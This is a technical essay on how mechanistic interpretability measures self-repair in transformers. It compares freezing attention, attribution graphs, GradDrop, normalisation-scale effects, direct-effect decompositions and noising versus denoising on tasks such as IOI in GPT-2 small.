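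In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a movie review, and copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the full difference between the two sentences. Copying only the part along the learned direction moved it by 0.86, and nearly all of the excess disappeared when the researchers held the attention weights fixed. The learned direction had made later heads attend much more to the verb. At the last word, where the model makes its prediction, freezing the attention weights removed none of the excess.

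The 0.90 applies to one particular intervention and doesn't measure how much attention matters in general. The paired sentences were often nearly identical, and we wouldn't expect a head's attention to shift much when one word changes. Zeroing a head may disturb later attention much more.

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act mostly by changing where later heads attend. They write into the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which makes those heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on sentences where the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one, and the Name Mover Heads attended to the first "John". Freezing the Name Mover Heads' attention weights would block this effect and make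 the S-inhibition heads look far less important than they are.

That experiment recomputed everything after the S-inhibition heads instead of using path patching, because later heads that write names depend on earlier ones. Path patching would have frozen the other heads, so the later ones could not have responded to changes in the earlier ones.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, rely on frozen attention. An attribution graph shows how a model gets from one prompt to its next token. To make one, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate them. Transcoders have many units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the output logits and the transcoders' errors. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

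The researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. With these frozen and transcoders replacing the MLPs, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. A feature's activity is then the sum of its incoming edges, up to the threshold at which it becomes active. Without the freezing, a feature's effect would depend on the activity of all the others, so an edge could not be given a single number.

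The drawback is that the graph can't show why a head attends where it does. For example, it shows information moving from "Mary" to the last position, but the heads' attention to "Mary" is taken as given.

A graph could therefore show the toy model's erasure but miss its backup. Suppose A and E are features, and B is a head that attends less to the right name when A is active. The graph would show the erasure, with an edge of +2.0 from A to the logit and a path of −1.0 from A through E. It would have nothing from A to B, because A influences B only through its attention weights. It would show B's contribution of 0.3, but not that this would triple without A. This is a plausible way for a real backup to work, since McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small attend less to a name when a Name Mover Head predicts it.

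Later work has tried to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns in terms of interactions between features and add these explanations to the attribution graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses another method, ACC++, which looks for signals in small subspaces of the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one token to another. ACC++ needs only one forward pass and uses neither transcoders nor patching.

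### Gradient methods that block a layer

Freezing components one by one requires a separate run for each, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching approximates the results with less compute. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, which is how fast the final output changes as the component's output changes. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every component at once.

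Attribution patching estimates the total effect, so compensation can hide a component here too. Suppose that, in the original toy model, B responds in proportion to A, writing 0.9 − 0.3 × A. Each unit of A adds 1 to the logit directly but removes 0.5 through E and 0.3 through B, so the gradient is 0.2. The estimated effect of zeroing A is then 0.2 × (−2.0) = −0.4, which equals the total effect. If E erased 0.7 of A's output, the gradient would be zero. Attribution patching would then give A a score of zero, even though A writes more towards the answer than any other component.

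In real models, when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in the linear approximation can be larger than their sum and can even flip the sign of the estimate.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a fix called GradDrop as part of their AtP* method. GradDrop runs a separate backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer while letting it continue along the residual stream. In the toy model with the original E, blocking B's layer gives 0.5 × (−2.0) = −1.0, and blocking E's layer gives 0.7 × (−2.0) = −1.4. These match the numbers in the table of frozen sets because blocking the gradient through a layer is the linear version of freezing it.

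GradDrop averages the absolute values of the estimates. If A, B and E each have their own layer, there are three passes. The pass that blocks A's layer gives zero, so the average is over the other two, and A's score is (1.0 + 1.4)/2 = 1.2. With the stronger erasure that made the plain gradient zero, those two passes give −0.6 and −1.4, so A still gets a score of 1.0.

The score is useful for finding important components, but it isn't the effect of any particular intervention. In the toy model, A's score is 1.2, while its total effect is 0.4 in size and its direct effect is 2.0. Because the score uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a component is helpful or harmful.

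GradDrop can't find a backup that does nothing until another component fails, because the gradient at the clean run only describes small changes to that run. On the IOI task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, it ranked a known backup above another head 67% of the time, barely better than the 65% for plain attribution patching. Running GradDrop after ablating the Name Mover Heads raised this to 78%. Subtracting the intact model's score from the post-ablation score raised it to 94%, the same as conditional co-ablation. Most of the improvement came from comparing the model before and after the ablation, and blocking layers contributed little here.

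The researchers also compared the methods on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. They ablated each model's four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method, to see which choice did the most further damage to the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Averaged over model families, the heads that GradDrop chose in the intact model did about 6.9 times as much damage as random heads, and those that conditional co-ablation chose did about 6.7 times as much. Qwen2.5-7B raises both averages because its ratio is about 22 for each method. Without it, conditional co-ablation's average falls to about 3.6.

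Some compensation happens inside a single head, so freezing later layers doesn't prevent it. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.45 to each of two positions that hold the right name, and 0.10 to a third that holds nothing useful. If a position with the name counts as 1 and the other as 0, the head's output is 0.9. Removing the first position by making its attention score extremely low leaves the other two weights to add up to 1, so the second position's weight rises to about 0.82, and so does its contribution to the output. The first position was supplying 0.45, but removing it lowers the output by only about 0.08. Holding the other weights at 0.45 and 0.10, so that they no longer add up to 1, would show the full loss of 0.45.

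The gradient has the same problem. Near the clean run, the output changes by only 0.045 per unit change in either position's score, so both positions look unimportant. GIM, which Edin and colleagues propose in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, changes the backward pass to account for such interactions, so that two positions holding the same name don't cancel out each other's importance.

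## Freezing the normalisation scale

Rushing and Nanda measured repair even for heads in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no later component can react. The cause is the normalisation scale, which is the standard deviation of the final stream's entries and so is proportional to the stream's length after subtracting the mean. Ablating a head usually reduces this length, and dividing by a smaller scale moves every logit further from zero.

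### How a change in scale alters a logit

Let r be the final residual stream in the clean run, w the token's unembedding direction and S the scale. Leaving out the constant, which the scale does not affect, the logit is

logit = (r · w)/S

Ablating the head adds Δh, the replacement output minus the original one, to the stream. If S′ is the scale afterwards, the new logit is

logit′ = ((r + Δh) · w)/S′ = (S/S′) × (r · w)/S + (S/S′) × (Δh · w)/S

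Here (r · w)/S is the clean logit, and (Δh · w)/S is ΔDE, the change in the head's direct contribution at the clean scale. Subtracting the clean logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the clean logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. With the scale frozen it would fall by 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the loss.

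How much of the loss is hidden depends mostly on the token's logit. With a clean logit of 25.5, the same 2% would hide the whole loss of 0.51. With a clean logit of −5, it would add 0.1 to the loss, bringing it to 0.61.

The same formula applies to the difference between two logits. Rushing and Nanda note that two tokens' logits can differ by about 10, so a ratio of 1.02 would change the difference by 0.2. That is sizeable, since a head's direct effect rarely exceeds a few logits. On the IOI task, where the clean logit difference is 3.56, the same ratio adds only about 0.07.

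Single logits should be centred first, because rescaling an offset shared by all tokens changes the first term without changing any probability.

For a head in an earlier layer, later components also change their outputs. These changes are added to ΔDE in the second term, so the scale multiplies them too.

### Why removing a head shortens the stream

Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 2, at right angles to the rest. The total length is √(100 + 4), or about 10.2. Zeroing the head reduces the length to 10, so the original length is about 1.02 times the new one. Replacing the head's output with another vector of length 2, also at right angles to the rest, leaves the total length unchanged.

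Real heads often write partly in the same direction as other components. If this head's output, of length 2, has a component of 0.2 along the rest of the stream, the total length is √(100 + 4 + 4), or 10.4. A replacement from an unrelated prompt would probably not line up with the stream, so resampling gives a ratio of about 1.019. Zeroing removes both the alignment and the head's own length, which gives a ratio of about 1.039. Mean ablation should usually fall between the two, because averaging many different outputs gives a shorter vector than a typical one.

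Rushing and Nanda's measurements follow this order. They ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. A lower scale raises a positive logit. These percentages show how often the scale fell, not how far. The researchers chose this head because it shows the effect well, and the top-2% filter probably exaggerates the effect, for the reason given earlier.

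Zero ablation can raise the right token's logit even when the head was helping. In the example with a logit of 10, this happens once the scale falls by more than 5%, because 9.5/0.95 is 10. Rushing and Nanda report that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%. They also found zero ablations that raised the logit in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the change in scale can explain the rise. Zero ablation doesn't always change the scale more than the other ablations do. It did for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, but for another, all three changed the scale by similar amounts.

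### The 30% figure

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, using the capped measure described earlier. The averages centred around 30% in many layers of most of their models, and they call the measure directional.

The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although elsewhere in the paper Rushing and Nanda describe it as a share of self-repair. If a head's total repair were 60% of its direct effect, and normalisation supplied 30% of the direct effect, normalisation would account for half of the repair.

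*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* gives a larger figure for a related quantity. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the researchers calculated each GPT-2 small head's direct effect first by direct logit attribution, with the scale fixed, and then by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and letting the last layer norm recompute its scale. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the second (95% interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned to use a constant scale, the difference was zero, as the formula predicts.

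The 49% shows that the choice of scale can change a direct effect substantially, but I would not read it as the amount of repair a typical important head receives. It covers every head and all kinds of tokens. Many heads contribute almost nothing to the correct token directly, and for them the rescaling of the existing logit can be larger than the contribution. The paper's formulas also have no centring step, so part of the difference may be an offset that all tokens share.

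### Smaller effects in 2026

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether normalisation could explain the changes they saw in later neurons. They compared the stream's length before and after the intervention on 50 pairs of true and false statements in each of three models. When they gave the core neurons their values from the opposite statement, the ratio of the two lengths, S/S′, lay between 0.992 and 1.080. It exceeded 1.03 only for Gemma-2-9B on false statements.

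Their main argument is that a scale is always positive, so changing it can enlarge or shrink a neuron's contribution but can't turn opposition into support. Yet all three neurons they examined closely, one in each model, made that switch as the core signal was reversed. The researchers also calculated how much of each neuron's change the scale could produce, which is (S/S′ − 1) times its clean contribution. In half the cases this had the wrong sign. The largest share was 4.5%, for a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B when they pushed the core neurons four times as far as in the ordinary swap, compared with at most 0.6% in the ordinary swap.

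The 4.5% is a share of one neuron's change, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured the effect of the scale on the whole logit. The published margins allow an estimate of the whole-output effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the swap reduced the margin on false statements from 11.86 to 7.16, with S/S′ at 1.024. At the clean scale the margin would have been about 6.99, so normalisation restored roughly 0.17 of the 4.87 loss, or 3%, which is still much less than 30%.

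The type of ablation probably explains much of the difference. A swap replaces a value with one from the opposite statement, which need not be smaller. Pushing the neuron further puts in a larger value, which can increase the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not carry over to interventions that delete a component, for which they still recommend fixing the scale.

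*Conditional Co-Ablation* deleted the three Name Mover Heads of GPT-2 small by zeroing them. The paper recorded the scale of every layer norm in the clean run and kept these scales fixed in the ablated runs. To find backups, it ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the ablation. Fixing the scales raised the chance that a known backup ranked above another head from 94.1% to 98.3%. Also fixing the mean that each layer norm subtracts gave 97.8%.

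This improvement is mostly due to the other heads, whose average growth fell from about zero to −0.030 when the scales were fixed. The backups kept 81% of their growth, which fell from 0.076 to 0.062 on the researchers' measure. With the scales free, removing the Name Mover Heads probably reduced the norm of the residual stream and enlarged the effects of all the surviving heads, including those unrelated to the task. Fixing the scales removed this general increase, which made the backups easier to distinguish from the other heads.

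The backups lost roughly 19% of their growth, which suggests that normalisation plays a modest role in how these heads respond. Growth is measured in squared logit changes, so the 19% is not a share of repair. Gupta and colleagues' split of the GPT-2 XL gap also suggests a modest role, with normalisation accounting for 0.14 of 0.97 logits.

| Study | Intervention | What the figure measures | Figure |
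|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample one head, on its top 2% of tokens | Normalisation's part of the gap as a share of the head's direct effect, capped | About 30% |
| *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* | Subtract one GPT-2 small head from the final stream | Difference between fixed-scale and recomputed-scale direct effects | 49% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zero ten copying heads in GPT-2 XL | Normalisation's share of the gap | 14% |
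| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Zero three heads in GPT-2 small | Backups' growth lost when all scales are fixed | 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap one or two MLP neurons | Largest share of a later neuron's change | 4.5% |

The task and the component's depth also matter. Predicting the next token in ordinary text can involve a logit far above the average, which rescaling can increase a lot, while the IOI margin is only a few logits. A head near the end of the network has few later components that could react, so normalisation accounts for more of any gap between its direct and total effects. The core neuron in Llama-3-8B is in layer 18 of 32, so many later components can still respond.

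### Neurons that act through the scale

Fixing the scale can also remove the effect an experimenter wants to measure. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, neurons in the last MLP that affect how spread out the model's prediction is. They have unusually large output weights but barely change tokens' logits relative to each other.

They can do this because, in GPT-2 small, the 768-dimensional residual stream has about a dozen directions that the unembedding maps to almost no change in any of the 50,257 logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream without favouring any token, so the final normalisation divides all the logits by a larger number and the model becomes less confident.

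For such a neuron ΔDE is close to zero, so the formula reduces to (S/S′ − 1) × logit. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens whose logits differ by 2.0, which gives the favoured token a probability of 0.88. If ablating an entropy neuron made S/S′ equal to 1.25, the difference would rise to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92. With the scale fixed, the neuron would appear to have no effect.

Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the scale recomputed and once with it fixed. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect went through the scale in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma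 2B. The researchers suspect that training choices such as dropout contribute to this difference, because a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had more directions that barely affect the unembedding's output.

These neurons can have a large effect. When GPT-2 small reads a 100-token passage twice, it becomes very confident during the second reading. Limiting neuron 11.2378 to its average activation from the first reading lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) by up to 70%. On ordinary text, this neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

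The GPT-2 models with constant scales provide an independent check. Ablating any of three entropy neurons increased the loss in GPT-2 medium, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found no effect in the constant-scale version. That version was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original, though the researchers doubt that losing the entropy neurons' effect explains all of the difference.

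Entropy neurons also make it harder to treat normalisation as a passive side effect of ablation. When Stolfo and colleagues forced an induction head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, which is roughly equivalent to switching it off, neuron 11.2378 became much less active on the repeated passages. Removing an early head can therefore change the length of the stream by changing how active a later neuron is. Measuring only direct contributions would attribute nearly all of this effect to normalisation, because the neuron writes so little towards any token. Some of the 30% could come from such reactions.

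### When to freeze the scale and when to report both

The normalisation scale should stay at its value from the clean run when measuring a head's direct effect. Otherwise, a head with no direct contribution can appear to have a direct effect because it changes the norm of the residual stream.

Whether to fix the scale when measuring the total effect depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how the model's output changes without a head should let the scale change, because the model divides by the new value. Someone who wants to know whether later heads and MLPs compensate should fix the scale. In the example of a last-layer head with a logit of 10, the total effect is −0.31 with the scale free and −0.50 with it fixed. Only the fixed version gives a gap of zero, which is correct when there are no later components.

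Reporting the effect under both the new scale and the clean one takes almost no extra computation, because the experimenter can divide the final residual stream from a single ablated run by each. Also fixing the scales of the layer norms inside the network requires a second run, because those scales change the inputs to later components. The second run is worth doing when the ablation removes several large heads, as in the IOI experiment. Rushing and Nanda recommend either fixing the scale or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the norm of the stream the most.

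A large difference between the two totals needs checking before anyone dismisses it as an artefact. If the ablated component writes mostly in directions that the unembedding ignores, the fixed-scale number misses its main function. Otherwise, the next step is to check whether any entropy neurons changed their activity in the ablated run. Repeating the ablation with those neurons held at their clean values would show how much of the change in scale they caused.

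## Freezing to clean or to ablated values

Every frozen component so far has kept its clean value. An experimenter can also freeze the later components at the values they take in the ablated run, which gives a second direct effect for the same ablation. With Y for the output, the two are:

clean reference: Y(A ablated, later components at clean values) − Y(A intact, later components at clean values)

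ablated reference: Y(A ablated, later components at ablated-run values) − Y(A intact, later components at ablated-run values)

The last term of the first line is the clean run, and the first term of the second line is the ablated run. The other two terms are mixed states that the experimenter has to build. Epidemiologists call the quantities on these two lines the "pure" and the "total" natural direct effect, as in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. The second name is confusing because a total direct effect is not a total effect.

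In the original toy model, freezing to clean values and freezing to ablated values give the same result. With B and E at their clean values, zeroing A takes the logit from 2.3 to 0.3. With both at their ablated-run values, it takes the logit from 3.9 to 1.9. The change is −2.0 in both cases because the logit is a plain sum once B and E are frozen. The two choices would agree in a real transformer for the same reason if every later component and the normalisation scale were frozen.

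The two direct effects differ once the model recomputes something that reads the sum. Suppose it recomputes the scale in all four states, and the rest of the residual stream has length 10 at right angles to the token's direction. Relative to a clean scale of 1, the logits 2.3, 0.3, 3.9 and 1.9 become 2.30, 0.31, 3.73 and 1.92. The direct effect is now −1.99 with the clean reference and −1.81 with the ablated one, because B and E write more towards the token in the ablated run. This lengthens the stream, so the model divides A's contribution by a larger number. The difference is much larger for probabilities. In the earlier two-token example, removing A lowers the probability by 0.33 with the later components at their clean values and by only 0.11 with them at their ablated-run values.

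### A backup behind a live MLP

One of the direct effects can be zero when an MLP is left live. Suppose heads A and B affect the logit only through a later MLP, which outputs the larger of their two values, max(A, B). In the clean run, A writes 1 and B writes 0. Ablating A sets its output to 0, and B then writes 1. The experimenter freezes B and leaves the MLP live.

The table compares this with McGrath and colleagues' toy model of complete self-repair, with its input set to 1. In that model, the backup also goes from 0 to 1, but the output is the sum A + B.

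| | Output is A + B | Output is max(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A ablated, B at its clean value | 0 | 0 |
| A intact, B at its ablated-run value | 2 | 1 |
| A ablated, B reacts | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect, clean reference | −1 | −1 |
| Direct effect, ablated reference | −1 | 0 |

In both models, B fully compensates for the loss of A. Subtracting the clean-reference direct effect from the total effect gives a gap of +1 in both. With the ablated reference, the gap is still +1 for the sum but 0 for the maximum, so an experimenter studying the maximum model would report no compensation even though B had replaced A completely. This is because the ablated reference measures how much A matters when B is already writing 1, and A makes no difference in that case if the output is a maximum.

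Freezing the MLP too would hide the repair whichever reference is used. A writes nothing directly to the logit, and the MLP outputs 1 before and after the ablation, so the direct and total effects are both zero, as is the gap between them. Freezing every downstream component makes the choice of reference irrelevant, but it detects only compensation that changes what some component writes to the output.

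### The three-way decomposition

VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what analysts often take as the indirect effect splits into a "pure" indirect effect and an interaction between the treatment and the mediator. For an ablation, the total effect becomes

total = pure direct + pure indirect + interaction

The pure direct effect is the one with the clean reference, and the pure indirect effect is the earlier indirect effect, with the later components' values taken from the ablated run. The interaction is

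Y(A ablated, later ablated) − Y(A ablated, later clean) − Y(A intact, later ablated) + Y(A intact, later clean)

where "later clean" and "later ablated" refer to the values of the later components. Adding the three parts makes the two mixed states cancel, which leaves the ablated run minus the clean run. The interaction also equals the ablated-reference direct effect minus the clean-reference one, so comparing the two direct effects is a way of measuring it.

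The usual gap is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. For the sum, the decomposition is 0 = −1 + 1 + 0, and all the compensation is pure indirect effect, because B's extra output would raise the logit even if A were intact. For the maximum, the decomposition is 0 = −1 + 0 + 1, and all the compensation is interaction, because B's extra output raises the logit only when A is missing.

Freezing to clean values is the better way to measure compensation because it includes both parts. If an MLP or the normalization scale is not frozen, another run with ablated values is still worthwhile, because it shows how much of the repair would not have helped the intact model.

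Freezing the later components at some other fixed value, such as a dataset average, gives the controlled direct effect at that value. The pure direct effect equals this controlled direct effect plus a "reference interaction", which corrects for the difference between the chosen value and the clean one. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. In the maximum model with B frozen at 0.5, ablating A lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, so the controlled direct effect is −0.5 and the reference interaction is another −0.5.

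### Corrupting a clean run and repairing a corrupted one

Vaidyanathan and colleagues study the same kind of interaction in activation patching, where the treatment is the prompt, clean or corrupted, and the mediator is a single head. They freeze no later components. They measure the head's effect in the context of each prompt, and the head interacts with everything that bypasses it, namely the residual stream running past it and the other heads in its layer.

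They compare two experiments, noising and denoising. Noising is the resample ablation described earlier, which gives the head its corrupted-prompt value in a clean run and measures the drop in the output. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and gives the head its clean value. In their scheme, the rise in the output is the pure indirect effect, which shows how far the head alone can move an output that the rest of the model isn't already producing. The drop from noising minus the rise from denoising equals the interaction, so the two experiments can give different results.

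On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only the 0.294 given earlier, which ranks it twelfth. The interaction is −2.281. Head 9.6 falls from second place to 142nd of 144, because corrupting it in the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.473.

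Copy suppression by head 10.7 probably explains part of this. In the clean run, ablating 9.9 weakens the suppression, which hides part of the loss. In the corrupted run, the prompt has no "Mary" for 10.7 to attend to, so more of what 9.9 writes should reach the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues classify negative interactions like this one as backup compensation, but anti-erasure would also make the interaction negative.

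### AND gates, OR gates and sums

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, had already explained the difference between noising and denoising in terms of logic gates. Noising finds the components necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising finds those sufficient to restore it. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the output back.

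In numbers, let A and B both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| How the output combines A and B | Noising A lowers the output by | Denoising A raises the output by | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR: max(A, B) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AND row matches a medical example by Pearl and Mackenzie, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells. A drug activates a protein, and the two then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment works.

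The interaction is −1 in the OR row but was +1 for the maximum in the backup example. The function is the same, but here A and B both switch off when the prompt changes, while the backup switches on when A switches off. Reversing the direction of one of the two changes reverses the sign of the interaction, so an interaction from a patching paper does not carry over directly to the decomposition of an ablation.

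Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. This fits a head that already writes towards the answer in the clean run, where its contribution is redundant, but not a backup that is inactive until another head fails. Such a backup outputs zero in the clean run, so denoising would restore a zero and miss it. Noising would miss it too, since replacing that zero with another output that doesn't contribute to the answer changes little.

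### When the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by noising and by denoising, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. For GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt differs only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. The correlation could be much lower in larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium with unrelated names and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task (completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one).

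They also proved a bound that helps to explain this pattern. Let δ_M be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses the head. The output is some function of the residual stream that the head writes to, and H is that function's matrix of second derivatives, which measures its curvature. Then

interaction = δ_M · H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature)

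H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram whose corners are the four states. Denoising and noising both add up the slope of the output as the head moves from its corrupted to its clean value, but denoising holds the bypass at its corrupted value and noising holds it at its clean value. The results differ only if the slope changes as the bypass moves, and the second derivative is the rate of that change.

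If the two prompts are similar enough that the head and the bypass each move half as far, the bound falls to a quarter of its value, as long as the curvature is no greater. The interaction is exactly zero if either one doesn't move, or if the rest of the network is linear between the four states. The bound is only an upper limit, so dissimilar prompts don't guarantee a large interaction. But when the researchers gradually moved six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

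The straight-line case is common in transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. Researchers often use these models to check whether methods recover a mechanism known in advance. Each program variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, so a patched component affects only the operations that read it. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was below 0.00001. Testing a patching method on them therefore gives little evidence of how it would handle the interactions in GPT-2.

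### The heads that each ranking misses

Noising tends to rank redundant heads low. It places the four backup heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads between 15th and 128th, while denoising places them between 4th and 12th. The interactions of these four heads are all negative.

A negative interaction doesn't prove that a head takes over when the Name Mover Heads fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads and measured the noising effect of each backup head again. For three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the effect barely changed. Head 9.0 runs in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0, so its output can't depend on theirs. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could react to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, and they may write more for "Mary" without a larger total effect if a later head such as 11.10 suppresses it more in response. Other heads did gain importance. The effect of 10.2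 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

Denoising misses a different group of heads, those that matter only alongside others. Nine heads in the IOI circuit help to detect that a name has occurred before. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranks only one of them there. Head 5.5 is second by noising, with an effect of 1.082, but its denoising effect is 0.020. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name and doesn't contain "Mary", so the later heads can't make use of a restored signal about repetition. S-inhibition head 8.6 is first by noising, with an effect of 1.214, and its denoising effect is −0.021.

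Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it can also remove the contrast needed to detect these heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name. The two rankings then nearly agree, and noising ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads, including 5.5, outside the top 26. A high correlation between the rankings therefore doesn't show that either includes the whole circuit.

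The effect of ablating a group of heads also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, so a single number for their importance would leave out one of these effects.

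MLPs also interact. In the greater-than task, ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so each MLP matters more when the other is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as MLP 2 partly compensating for MLP 1, although two redundant MLPs would also have a joint effect larger than the sum.

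In epidemiology, *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argued against treating such interactions as a statistical nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow this view and suggest using the sign and size of the interaction to sort heads by role. The sorting is rough, because the heads that detect repeated names and the two negative heads all have positive interactions with the rest of the model. Yet ablating an S-inhibition head makes the detectors less useful and the negative heads less harmful. Ablating head 8.6, for example, reduces the harm from head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62.

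### Using both directions to find a circuit

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases a search method on the disagreement between noising and denoising. The method sorts edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input, into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes a separate amount, like the sum in the table of gates.

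They argue that noising can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. The common search algorithm ACDC tests edges one at a time and deletes those that barely affect the output. When it reaches an OR gate with two edges, it deletes the first because the second is enough to maintain the output. It then keeps the second, because deleting that one would change the output. Which edge survives depends on the order of the search. Gradient estimates do worse and miss both edges, because neither has much effect in the clean run.

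Chen and colleagues therefore ran both searches on GPT-2 small. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. To test the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one.

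The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function in the IOI circuit, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. This supports the link between OR gates and redundancy, at least on one task in one small model.

The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more, some additive edges will be mislabelled as AND edges because the shorter denoising list left them out. Chen and colleagues give both searches the same number of edges, which reduces the problem but can't show that any particular edge has the right label. Their combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from noising alone, but removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage, as expected if they include more of the redundant edges.

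### States that no prompt produces

All these comparisons mix values from different runs, and the choice of replacement values affects how unusual the resulting combination is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from other real prompts, on the grounds that zeros and averages can take the model too far from activations it could have. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that no input produces the average activation that Wang and colleagues patched in, so there is no corresponding corrupted run in which to do the denoising.

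Frozen values taken from real runs can still form a combination that no real run produces. With clean values, the later heads write what they wrote when A was working, even though A's output is now missing. With ablated values, they write what they wrote when A was missing, even though its output is now present. If the experimenter freezes everything, this doesn't affect the arithmetic, because no component reads the mixed stream. An MLP left unfrozen does read it, and may respond in a way that training never shaped.

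This especially affects the split between pure indirect effect and interaction. In the maximum model, the pure indirect effect is zero because the MLP outputs 1 when A and B are both 1. But B writes 1 only when A is ablated, so the model reaches that state only if an experimenter creates it. If the MLP instead output 2 in that state, all the compensation would count as pure indirect effect and none as interaction, even though the clean run, the ablated run and the gap would be the same.

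## What the gap can and cannot show

The gap measures how much the later components changed the output in response to an ablation. Calling that change compensation adds the claims that the ablated component was supplying something and that the later components made up for its loss. The gap alone can't establish these claims or rule them out, since both can be false when it is large and true when it is zero.

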